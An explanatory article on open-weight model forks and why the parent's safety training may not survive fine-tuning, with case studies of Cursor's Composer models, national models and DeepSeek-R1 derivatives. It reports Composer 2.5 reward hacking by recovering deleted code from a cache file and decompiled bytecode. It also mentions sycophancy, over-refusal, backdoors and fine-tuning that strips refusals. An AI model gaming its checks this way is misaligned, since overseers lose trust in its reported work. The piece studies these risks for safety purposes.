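# Forks of open-weight language models in proprietary systems: what happens to the parent's safety properties

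## What a fork of an open-weight model is, and what comes with the download

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and many commercial products are built from them. A company downloads a published model, trains it further on its own data, perhaps compresses it to make it cheaper to run, and sells access to the result without letting customers see the weights.

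The developer of the original model has usually tested it before release and reported, for example, that it declines almost every request for help with a weapon. Only some of those statements still hold for the closed product after the company's changes. A few described filters that the original developer ran on its own servers, not the weights themselves.

### Open weights, parents and forks

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data and code are public. People often call such models "open source", a label that Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes as "imprecise but evocative shorthand". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also requires the complete code for training and running the model in its Open Source AI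 Definition, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models do not normally count as open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and leaves out the training code. A company that has only the weights can run and change the model, but it cannot look up what data the model was trained on, and it cannot repeat the original developer's safety training if its own changes weaken the effects of that training.

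The released model is the parent. A fork is a model that someone makes by changing the parent's weights or by building them into a new model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses a similar working definition. It counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them, but not if the two models share only an architecture or code.

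A fork can itself be forked, and the chain of parents behind a model is its lineage. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants and spanned five generations. Of the eighteen models made directly from IBM's, thirteen were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen had descendants. A company that downloads a fourth-generation model takes on whatever the makers of the second, third and fourth generations did to the weights. Provenance is what one knows about a model's lineage and the changes made at each step, together with the evidence for it.

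### How developers make a fork

Most forks involve further training. The developer feeds the model text, computes a loss *L* (a number that measures how wrong its predictions were) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The developer repeats this many thousands of times. Training methods differ in the text they use, how they define the loss and how many of the weights they allow to change.

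Continued pretraining uses the model's original training objective, predicting the next token of ordinary text, on a large body of material from a new domain such as medicine or computer code. The run is long and can change every weight. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data or tasks. Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data than continued pretraining. It trains the model on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants, which makes those answers more likely. Safety training, which makes a model decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, is also largely fine-tuning, so a company that later fine-tunes the model is using the same kind of process that trained it to refuse.

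In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them (for example, by whether a program passes its tests or a human rater prefers the reply), and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5 to 30 per cent of a model's weights changed appreciably, but that these were scattered through nearly all of its weight matrices, so the changes cannot be isolated to a few layers. Commercial developers often use several training methods in sequence. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, describes putting the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through continued pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for the product.

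Full training of a large model is expensive, and low-rank adapters (often called LoRA) are the usual way around the cost. The developer freezes a weight matrix *W* of the parent and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is a small number the developer chooses. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers each, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million. Every entry of *W′* can still differ from the corresponding entry of *W*, so the count of trained numbers is very little guide to how far the fork's behaviour has moved, though it is a good guide to what the fork cost to make.

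Most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters of this kind, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). A company can ship the adapter as a separate file beside the parent, so that anyone with both files can see what the company added, or it can add *BA* to *W* and keep only the sum. If the company stores the parent's weights in compressed form, it has to expand them, add the adapter and compress the result again. Each such cycle introduces a relative error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, according to *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026).

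Two other methods, merging and quantization, can produce a fork without training. Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them. A merged model therefore has several parents, while a fine-tuned model has one, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses this difference to sort models by lineage. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser grid, so that it takes fewer bits to store. The larger of the two open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights, which would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits, which reduces the file to about 65 gigabytes. It carried out the last stages of training with the weights already in that format and released the model in its quantized form. When a third party quantizes a model after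 its release, the parent's developer may never have tested the resulting weights.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is not a fork of the teacher, because the developer copies none of the teacher's weights. It may well be a fork of a third model, though, if the developer started from that model's weights. Its provenance then includes both the model that supplied the weights and the teacher whose outputs shaped its behaviour.

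Anyone in the chain can also maliciously alter a model. One way is to insert a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoor insertion among the changes that can damage a model's safety, alongside fine-tuning, merging, quantization, distillation and pruning (the deletion of weights). It also notes that a long supply chain gives any single participant more opportunity to insert a backdoor and makes it harder to identify who was responsible afterwards.

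### The layers of safety, and which of them are in the download

When people use a model through its developer's own app or programming interface, several protections help keep a harmful request from getting a harmful answer, but only some of them are in the model's weights.

| Layer | Where it sits | In the download? | What the maker of a fork can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the weights, as knowledge the model lacks | Yes | Supply the missing knowledge by later training |
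| Safety training | In the weights | Yes | Weaken or strengthen it, by accident or on purpose |
| Chat template and system prompt | In text files and settings around the weights | Usually | Keep, edit or replace them |
| Developer filters | In separate classifiers on the developer's servers | No | Build its own |
| Account monitoring | In the developer's customer records and procedures | No | Build its own |

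Before training begins, the developer can filter the data, removing, for example, texts on dangerous biology so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied filtering specifically as a safeguard for open-weight models, since a copy of the model also lacks what the original never learned. OpenAI filtered the data for its open-weight models in this way and then trained them to refuse a wide range of requests. The tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior, so a company cannot open the file and check that it is still in place.

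The chat template, which is easier to overlook, is the fixed pattern of markers that separates messages and labels each with its sender. The system prompt is the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. OpenAI trained its open-weight models on a template that also ranks the senders, so that a system message outranks one from the application's developer, which outranks one from the user. A company that substitutes its own template leaves the weights unchanged but may still lose some of this behaviour, because the markers the model learned it from are gone.

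Developer filters are classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around a hosted model, typically to screen requests and answers. With account monitoring, the developer follows customers over time and cuts off those who misuse the service. Neither comes with the weights. A developer can publish a filter next to its model, but as Casper and colleagues point out, whoever runs the model can trivially switch it off, and nobody can monitor the copies centrally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise traces the basic difficulty of open-weight safety to these external safeguards. OpenAI chose the title "model card" over its usual "system card" because other companies would build the open-weight models into their own systems, and some would need extra safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's hosted products.

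A fork also does not automatically receive the developer's later corrections. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o and restored the previous version, after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer cannot do that to weights that are already on other people's machines. A company with a fork has to notice that the parent model's developer has issued a fix, and then either repeat its own training on the corrected model or find some other remedy.

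The maker of a closed product hosts its own fork, so it can add filters and monitor accounts as the parent's developer did. This is one advantage it has over a private person who runs a downloaded model at home. The maker decides whether to use these safeguards, and the parent's documentation cannot be used to tell whether it does.

### What a safety result measures

The most common measure in this field is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Some papers call it the attack success rate. If a model fulfils 10 of 400 harmful requests, its rate is 2.5 per cent. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose, whether they asked plainly or used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals), and who or what judged the answers. Rates from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for comparing a parent with its fork.

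A model can achieve a low rate by refusing too much, and one that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore also check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests. Hugging Face encountered this in the summer of 2026 while investigating a break-in to its platform by an experimental OpenAI model. According to Hall, the commercial American models the company tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A customer who receives such a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the weights or from a filter in front of them.

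That ambiguity affects published results as well. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs a risk control system around its official service, so *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives safety results for the open-weight model R1 both with and without it. The figures for other companies' models in the same comparison reflect both the model's own behaviour and whatever external controls those companies use. For anyone who downloads R1, the results without risk control are the better starting point, because the other set includes the effects of a system that does not come with the weights.

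### The provenance problem

A safety result applies to one set of weights in one configuration, which includes the chat template, the system prompt, the filters and any tools the model can use. *R*(*W*, *c*) denotes the result of a given test on weights *W* in configuration *c*. The parent's developer has published *R*(*W*ₚ, *c*ₚ), but the closed product runs weights *W*𝒻 in configuration *c*𝒻, so its customers need *R*(*W*𝒻, *c*𝒻). The two results can differ even when the company has not trained the model, because it has still replaced *c*ₚ with its own configuration.

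Any fork raises the questions of what its parent is and whether the parent's result carries over to it. Casper and colleagues put the questions of provenance research slightly differently, as "What model is this?" and what modifications it has undergone since its release. A complete history of modifications would help but would not settle whether the result carries over, because one can know exactly which data a company used for fine-tuning without knowing how that data affected the model's refusals.

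The company that made the fork knows, or should know, its immediate parent, and is mainly unsure which of the parent's safety properties carried over. Its customers may not know the parent or what carried over. Even public repositories record parentage unreliably. Hugging Face has a metadata field for a model's parent, but *modelDNA* (2026) describes it as optional, unverified and frequently absent. A closed product need not have a public entry.

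For ordinary refusals, the parent's identity mostly stops mattering once somebody has tested the fork itself, because a direct measurement is better than an inference from the parent. The parent matters more for flaws that a standard test would miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses along with its abilities. A tester who knows the lineage knows which published attacks to try first. A backdoor is the extreme case, since a test that never contains the trigger will not reveal it.

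A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model was derived from another. A positive result establishes descent but doesn't show that the fork kept any of its parent's safety behaviour. Checking for that behaviour requires re-evaluation, which means running the safety tests on the fork itself instead of relying on its parent's results. The evaluator needs access to the product as customers use it, and the results may no longer apply if the vendor retrains the model or changes the filters the following week.

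## Case reports: products and national models built on another developer's weights

Few commercial forks are as well documented as Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Cursor released on 19 March 2026. Cursor did not name the parent model at launch, but an outside developer identified it within hours and Cursor confirmed it. Cursor's technical report then described the choice of parent, the training and the tests, so anyone can check what the company measured before selling the model.

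### How the parent of Composer 2 came to light

Cursor sells a code editor in which a language model reads, writes and runs programs for the user. By the time it launched its Composer 2 model, it had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor also resells models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described Composer 2 on launch day as an attempt to keep pace with those two companies.

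Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), gave prices and coding scores and attributed the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, so readers could infer that Composer 2 had a parent, though it might have been one of Cursor's own models. Neither the original post nor a later version that links to the technical report names the parent.

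Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger also told Bloomberg that the company had trained Composer 2 exclusively on code, and that it would not help anyone with taxes or poems. At most, this describes Cursor's own share of the training, and the technical report calls even that data only "code-dominated". The parent, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a general-purpose model, and Cursor started from weights that contained whatever it had learned about other subjects, such as toxicology. How much of that Composer 2 can still produce has to be measured, but a customer who took Sanger at his word might assume that the model had never learned any toxicology and see no reason to test for it.

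The developer who identified the parent, known online as Fynn, did so from the model's name, without examining its behaviour. According to VentureBeat, Fynn set up a local proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet, and read the name of the model that the editor was requesting. The name ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which seems to give the parent, the training method (reinforcement learning) and perhaps a date, 17 March, two days before the launch.

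A label like this is fairly weak evidence on its own, because whoever runs the servers can call a model anything. Composer 2's origin was settled only when Cursor admitted it. A label can also be incomplete. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which left out the continued pretraining. Labels are also easy to hide. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

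Accounts differ on who discovered that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) mentions only users who spotted references to Kimi. VentureBeat gives the most specific account, including the method and the identifier itself. The accounts may all be partly right, as several people could have been looking at once.

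Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed within hours that the company had started from an open-source base. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Sanger calling the omission "a miss" and promising to do better with the next model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 20 March. Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting and training platform, under "an authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still questioned whether the launch had met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. Moonshot's permission concerned the use of the weights, and its statement contained no assessment of what Cursor's training had done to them.

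### What a quarter of the compute means

Robinson added that only about a quarter of the compute (the total amount of calculation) behind the final model came from the parent. The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a narrower quantity. If Moonshot used an amount *C* of compute on the parent, Cursor used about 3*C* more, for a total of about 4*C*.

For Composer 2.5, which has the same parent, Cursor states on its product page that 85 per cent of the compute went into its own additional training. That leaves *C* as 15 per cent of the total, so the total is about 6.7*C* and Cursor's part is about 5.7*C*, nearly double what it used for Composer 2. This assumes that Cursor counted compute the same way for both models, and its technical report gives no totals that would let an outsider check.

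These figures are a fair answer to the charge that Cursor had merely relabelled Kimi. They are much less informative about safety, because a customer who knows that 75 or 85 per cent of the compute was Cursor's can't infer from it how often the model refuses harmful requests. More training gives the parent's refusals more opportunity to change, but compute, like the number of trained weights, is a poor guide to how much they changed. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating practice answers. Cursor also describes the weight updates as small, with each step's changes to a model of about a trillion weights compressing to a handful of gigabytes, although small changes can add up over a long run.

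### What Cursor measured, and what it left out

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it is divided into many sub-networks and uses only some of them, about 32 billion weights, for each token. The technical report lists two other candidates for the parent model, GLM-5 from Zhipu and DeepSeek V3.2, both also from Chinese developers. Cursor ran its own tests on all three.

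One test asked about facts that a programmer would otherwise have to look up. Cursor collected moments at which an earlier Composer model had needed to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned them into questions. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2 per cent correctly, GLM-5 79.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9. Another test, of state tracking, required the model to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. The score is the average distance in characters from the correct file, so lower is better, and here DeepSeek V3.2 led with 66, ahead of Kimi K2.5 with 86 and GLM-5 with 92. Cursor also measured how well each model predicted the company's private code, which none of them should have seen in training. For a text of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the measure is

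NLL = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that finds the code less surprising gets a lower total. DeepSeek V3.2 came out at 11.75 million, Kimi K2.5 at 13.81 million and GLM-5 at 14.11 million.

Kimi K2.5 therefore did best on coding knowledge but worse than DeepSeek V3.2 on the other two tests. Cursor says it chose Kimi K2.5 for its generally strong performance and for practical reasons, such as how efficiently it ran on the company's infrastructure. VentureBeat adds that Western developers offered few alternatives. It argues that OpenAI's larger open-weight model uses too few weights per token (5.1 billion) for the job and had a reputation for responding poorly to heavy further training. Cursor's report does not discuss the OpenAI model. Cursor's account of the selection also does not mention how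 the candidates responded to harmful requests.

When Cursor compared the candidates, it did not consider their scores as coding agents, because such abilities "can drastically change during the RL stage". On CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work, the score rose from 36.0 for the parent, Kimi K2.5, to 61.3 for the fork, Composer 2. Nobody has shown that refusals changed by a comparable amount in the same training. But since Cursor did not rely on the parent's results for the behaviour it was training and measuring at every stage, it would be odd to rely on them for behaviour it was not measuring.

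The same results show that a model's score can change with its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions, even when its weights stay fixed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0 in Moonshot's own report and 65.1 in Cursor's harness. Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5, scored 73.7, a gain of 0.7 points over Moonshot's figure and 8.6 over the figure from Cursor's harness.

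Cursor's reinforcement learning could change every weight in the parent model. It rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, along with coding style and communication. It penalized poor use of tools, such as making a to-do list and then abandoning it. The developers also watched for odd habits and corrected them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used the terminal for almost everything. The report describes no reward for declining harmful requests, so none of the described rewards served to maintain the tendency to decline, though it may have survived the training.

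The tests of the finished model follow the same priorities. Apart from running coding benchmarks, Cursor checked how the model handled ambiguous requests and user interruptions, whether it followed instructions and rules, and how good its code and comments were. One test measured whether it refrained from editing files when the user had only asked a question. This is perhaps the closest thing to a safety test in the report, since an agent that edits without permission can do damage. The report doesn't give the rate at which either Composer 2 or Kimi K2.5 complies with harmful requests.

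The report mentions refusals once, in a note to the benchmark results. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Cursor scored the blocked tasks as zero. This scoring is reasonable for a coding benchmark, whose tasks are presumably legitimate, but it gives a model without filters a small advantage in comparisons of coding models.

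Cursor had the means to test the fork in the form that customers use. During training, it evaluated the model with a pinned copy of its production servers and its client software, so that the model would behave in tests as it did for users. It also ran practice sessions in isolated virtual machines with controlled internet access. Composer 2 can run shell commands and edit files, so it may do harm through its actions, while a question-and-answer test would cover only the text it writes. A safety test would therefore need tasks suited to a programming agent. With the equipment Cursor describes, adding one would have mostly meant writing those tasks and deciding how to grade them.

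### Composer 2.5 and the models after it

Cursor kept its promise about disclosure. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published on 18 May 2026, states that the new model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The post reports better coding results and describes a new training method. When the model makes a particular mistake in a long session, such as calling a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a short hint at that point, see how it changes the model's predictions, and train the model to make the improved predictions without the hint. Cursor used the method for behaviours from coding style to communication. In principle a company could also use it on refusals, though the post mentions no such use.

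Cursor also reported an unwanted behaviour in the post. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of them, the developers deleted a feature from a working program and asked the model to write it again. Composer 2.5 sometimes found ways to pass without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case it found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover the deleted function's signature, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring. They are useful evidence about safety in a broad sense, because they show a trait that the fork's own training encouraged and that a study of the parent might never have revealed. However, Cursor did not report how often they occurred, and they do not show whether the model declines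 harmful requests. The Indian Express went further than the post when it wrote that Cursor had warned that the new model was more susceptible to reward hacking. Cursor wrote that large-scale synthetic training can cause the problem, but did not compare rates.

Outsiders have also tested Composer 2.5, at least for programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it came third on an independent index of coding agents with 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, each in its own developer's harness. Outsiders can therefore measure a closed fork if they are willing to pay for the queries. The article also notes that Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the additional training.

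Cursor's technical report, two launch posts and product page give no harmful-compliance rate for Composer 2 or 2.5. Cursor or an outside tester may have published one somewhere less prominent. But customers cannot tell from the documents Cursor offers them whether Composer 2 is less safe than Kimi K2.5, equally safe or safer.

A rate, if anyone published one, might go out of date quickly. According to its product page, Cursor deploys versions of Composer, uses real users' reactions as a training signal, and releases improved versions several times a day. The changes within a day are probably slight, but developers usually report safety results once per named release, and testing that infrequently would miss any gradual drift between releases.

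Cursor may not keep relying on Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported that in June 2026 the company said it was training its next model from scratch, without an open-source base. Such a model would have no parent to inherit safety properties from, but it would need safety tests just as much. SpaceX has also bought Cursor, and according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. Someone who looks up Grok Build will not easily connect it with a dispute about Composer and Kimi, so a useful record of lineage has to follow the weights through changes of owner and name.

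### National models

Governments that want their own language model face much the same choice as Cursor, but their goal is often independence, which makes relying on another developer's weights more awkward. In March 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, with partial funding from the government's AI programme, Geniac. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

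The configuration file published with a model's weights specifies details that software needs to load them, such as the type and size of the layers. On its own, the file is evidence of a shared architecture, but a developer could in principle adopt DeepSeek's design, train the weights from scratch, and end up with much the same file. Comparing the weights themselves is a stronger check, but outsiders can do this only when both models are available for download, and Composer 2 is not.

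The same commentary identifies another Geniac model, from the Japanese company Abeja, and Singapore's flagship model SEA-LION as derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. Both developers have disclosed the parent by publishing models with "Qwen" in the name. The commentary raises concerns about national dependence on Chinese developers but does not discuss safety tests. This dependence also matters for safety because, when several countries and companies build on the same few parents, a flaw in one parent can reach many products that users may not realize are related.

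A South Korean government programme required participating companies to develop their own models. In January 2026 the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage, one of the participants, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from one of Zhipu's. Upstage presented its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. Naver, another participant, acknowledged that its model used a vision encoder (the part that converts images into a form the language model can process) from Alibaba's Qwen. Later that month the government dropped Naver from the programme for failing to meet its independence requirement.

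Public suspicion is unreliable evidence of a fork, since the same sort of accusation proved right about Composer 2 and wrong about Upstage. The Upstage case also shows that an innocent developer needs records from the training run to clear itself. Naver's case is less clear-cut. Its model is a fork in the sense used here because it incorporates another developer's trained component, but the language part may be entirely Naver's own work. If so, safety results for Qwen as a whole would be a poor guide to how the model answers written requests, though a weakness in Qwen's handling of images might well be inherited through the encoder.

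### Two forks with published tests

Perplexity and Microsoft both made forks of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and published the weights with test results. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, released R1 1776 in February. It trained the fork to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, then tested it on more than a thousand examples in several languages, with human annotators and language models as judges. The company also ran mathematics and reasoning tests to check that the new training had not damaged the model's abilities.

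Perplexity did re-evaluate the model, but its censorship test measured a fairly specific property. A model should answer questions about forbidden political topics and refuse requests for help with a weapon. Training it to stop refusing the first might also weaken its refusal of the second, and neither Perplexity's test nor a mathematics test could detect this.

Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, released in April 2025, was meant both to answer blocked questions and to reduce harmful output. Microsoft tested it against DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776 on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reported that it produced less harmful content than either. A customer of Composer 2 would need the same kind of comparison. Microsoft chose the test and graded its own work, but it also published the weights, so others can repeat the comparison. This makes the claim much more useful than the same claim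 about a closed product.

Both forks were also meant to change what the parent refuses, so their makers had an obvious reason to measure refusals. For Cursor, any change in refusals would have been a side effect, so it is unsurprising that the company measured coding performance.

| Model | Parent | Did the maker declare it at launch? | How it became known | Did the maker publish safety tests of the fork? |
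|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | No | Identifier in network traffic, then Cursor's admission | None in its main documents |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Yes | Launch post | None in its main documents; examples of reward hacking |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | DeepSeek V3 | No | Configuration files | Unclear |
| Abeja's model | Qwen | Yes, in the name | Declaration | Unclear |
| SEA-LION | Qwen | Yes, in the name | Declaration | Unclear |
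| Naver's model | Qwen (vision encoder only) | No | Public accusation, then Naver's acknowledgement | Unclear |
| R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, in the name | Declaration | Yes, on censored topics |
| MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Declaration | Yes, including harmful requests |

### The forks that nobody counts

These eight models are too few and too selectively chosen to establish general patterns, such as whether makers who declare a parent also tend to publish safety tests. Each model is included because its maker named the parent or because somebody else discovered it. A fork whose maker successfully concealed the parent would not appear.

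Companies have reasons not to disclose that a model is built on another developer's weights. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation depended partly on its reputation as a research company, and that a Chinese parent model was awkward at a time of tension between the United States and China. The Decoder suspects that Cursor did not want to concede that it could not build a leading model by itself. Both explanations are guesses about motive, and Cursor has called the omission a mistake. Whatever Cursor's motive was, the same incentives apply to many firms whose network traffic nobody has inspected.

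Cursor's earlier models, Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, probably also started from another developer's weights. This follows if two descriptions are accurate: Cursor called Composer 2 its first continued pretraining run, and The Decoder described the model announced in June 2026 as Cursor's first fully self-trained one, in contrast to earlier Composer models with an open-source base. Neither the technical report nor either launch post names a parent for Composer 1 or Composer 1.5. Composer 1.5 blocked the kind of interception Fynn used to identify its successor.

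## Theory: why further training can undo safety training

None of the rewards that Cursor described for Composer 2 depended on whether the model declined harmful requests, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same gap. The developers minimize

*L*(*w*) = −average of log *p*(*y* | *x*; *w*)

where *w* is the list of all the model's weights and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer *y* after the request *x*. The average runs over the company's own examples. Suppose these are all about tax forms. Two models that answer them equally well have the same loss, even if one refuses every request for help with a weapon and the other refuses none. If refusals begin to weaken during training, nothing pushes the weights back, unless the company adds safety examples or a penalty for departing from the parent.

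This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on tax forms has no term for chemistry either, and a fork trained on them can keep most of its parent's knowledge of chemistry. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Most refusals disappeared, while scores on knowledge tests fell much less. A theory therefore has to explain why fine-tuning removes refusals more easily than knowledge.

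### A small change in the weights

Let *S*(*w*) be the safety loss, for example the average of −log *p* for a suitable refusal over a set of harmful requests. A lower value means a safer model. If fine-tuning changes the parent's weights from *w* to *w* + *d*, then for small changes

*S*(*w* + *d*) − *S*(*w*) ≈ *g*·*d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*

Here *d* lists the change in each weight. The gradient *g* lists the slopes of the safety loss *S*, meaning how fast *S* rises as each weight increases. The term *g*·*d* multiplies each slope by the matching change and adds up the results. The Hessian *H* is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the weights move. The term ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd* measures the effect of this curvature.

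If safety training has brought *S* to a minimum, every slope is zero, so the first term is zero too. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume such a minimum in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, and acknowledge that the assumption is idealized. The curvature term can't be negative at a minimum, so a small change to such a parent can only raise its safety loss or leave it unchanged.

For example, if a model has two weights, fine-tuning changes them by *a* and *b*, and the safety loss goes from zero to 50*a*², then both slopes are zero at the start and *H* has 100 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A change of *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 gives a first term of zero and a second term of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Doubling both changes raises the second term to 2.0, four times as much. The probability of a refusal that was almost certain in the parent falls to about 61 per cent after the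 smaller change and 14 per cent after the larger one. Changing *b* alone leaves the safety loss at zero.

In a real model, directions like *a* seem to be rare. Springer and colleagues show that if fine-tuning moved *n* weights a distance η in a random direction, the expected rise in safety loss would be about η²/(2*n*) times the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*. With billions of weights and only a few sensitive directions, this rise would be close to zero. Harmless fine-tuning does damage refusals, so it presumably moves the weights in directions that are far from random.

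One possible reason is that training on a task moves the weights in the opposite direction from training on refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of safety examples with those of tasks such as mathematics and coding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The safety gradients occupied few dimensions, the task gradients occupied many, and the two were often negatively correlated. If *u* is the task gradient, one training step is *d* = −η*u*, so the first term of the expansion is −η *g*·*u*, which is positive when *g* and *u* point in opposing directions. This explanation requires *g* not to be exactly zero, which is plausible if the parent's developer had to balance safety against helpfulness. If the explanation is right, a fork starts losing safety at the first training step,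 and loses more on some tasks than on others.

Springer and colleagues argue that safety can worsen even if *g* is zero and the first step avoids every sensitive direction, because later steps can turn toward those directions. In the two-weight model, let the task loss be −*b*(1 + *a*). At the start only *b* affects this loss, so the first step changes only *b*. Once *b* has grown, raising *a* also lowers the task loss, so training changes both. If *t* is the amount of training (the number of steps times their size), *b* is at first roughly *t* and *a* roughly *t*²/2, so the safety loss 50*a*² is roughly 12.5*t*⁴. Doubling *t* from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore raises the safety loss sixteenfold, from about 0.02 to about 0.32. A company that tested such a fork early in training would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the rest of the run was safe.

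Their proof gives this fourth-power growth as a minimum for the early part of training, under three conditions: a few directions contain nearly all the safety curvature, the first step barely moves along them, and the curvature of the task loss bends the path towards them. The experimental support is partial. They found concentrated curvature in Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They also computed an overlap score, essentially *d*ᵀ*Hd* for the finished update, which was mostly higher for the data sets that did more harm. This pattern held for full fine-tuning but not for the more common low-rank adapters. They did not measure the bending, which still takes too much computation, so it is unclear how many real forks meet the third condition.

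### Refusals in the first few words

The expansion is silent on what the sensitive weights do. According to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its untrained base at each position in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

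*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for it. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

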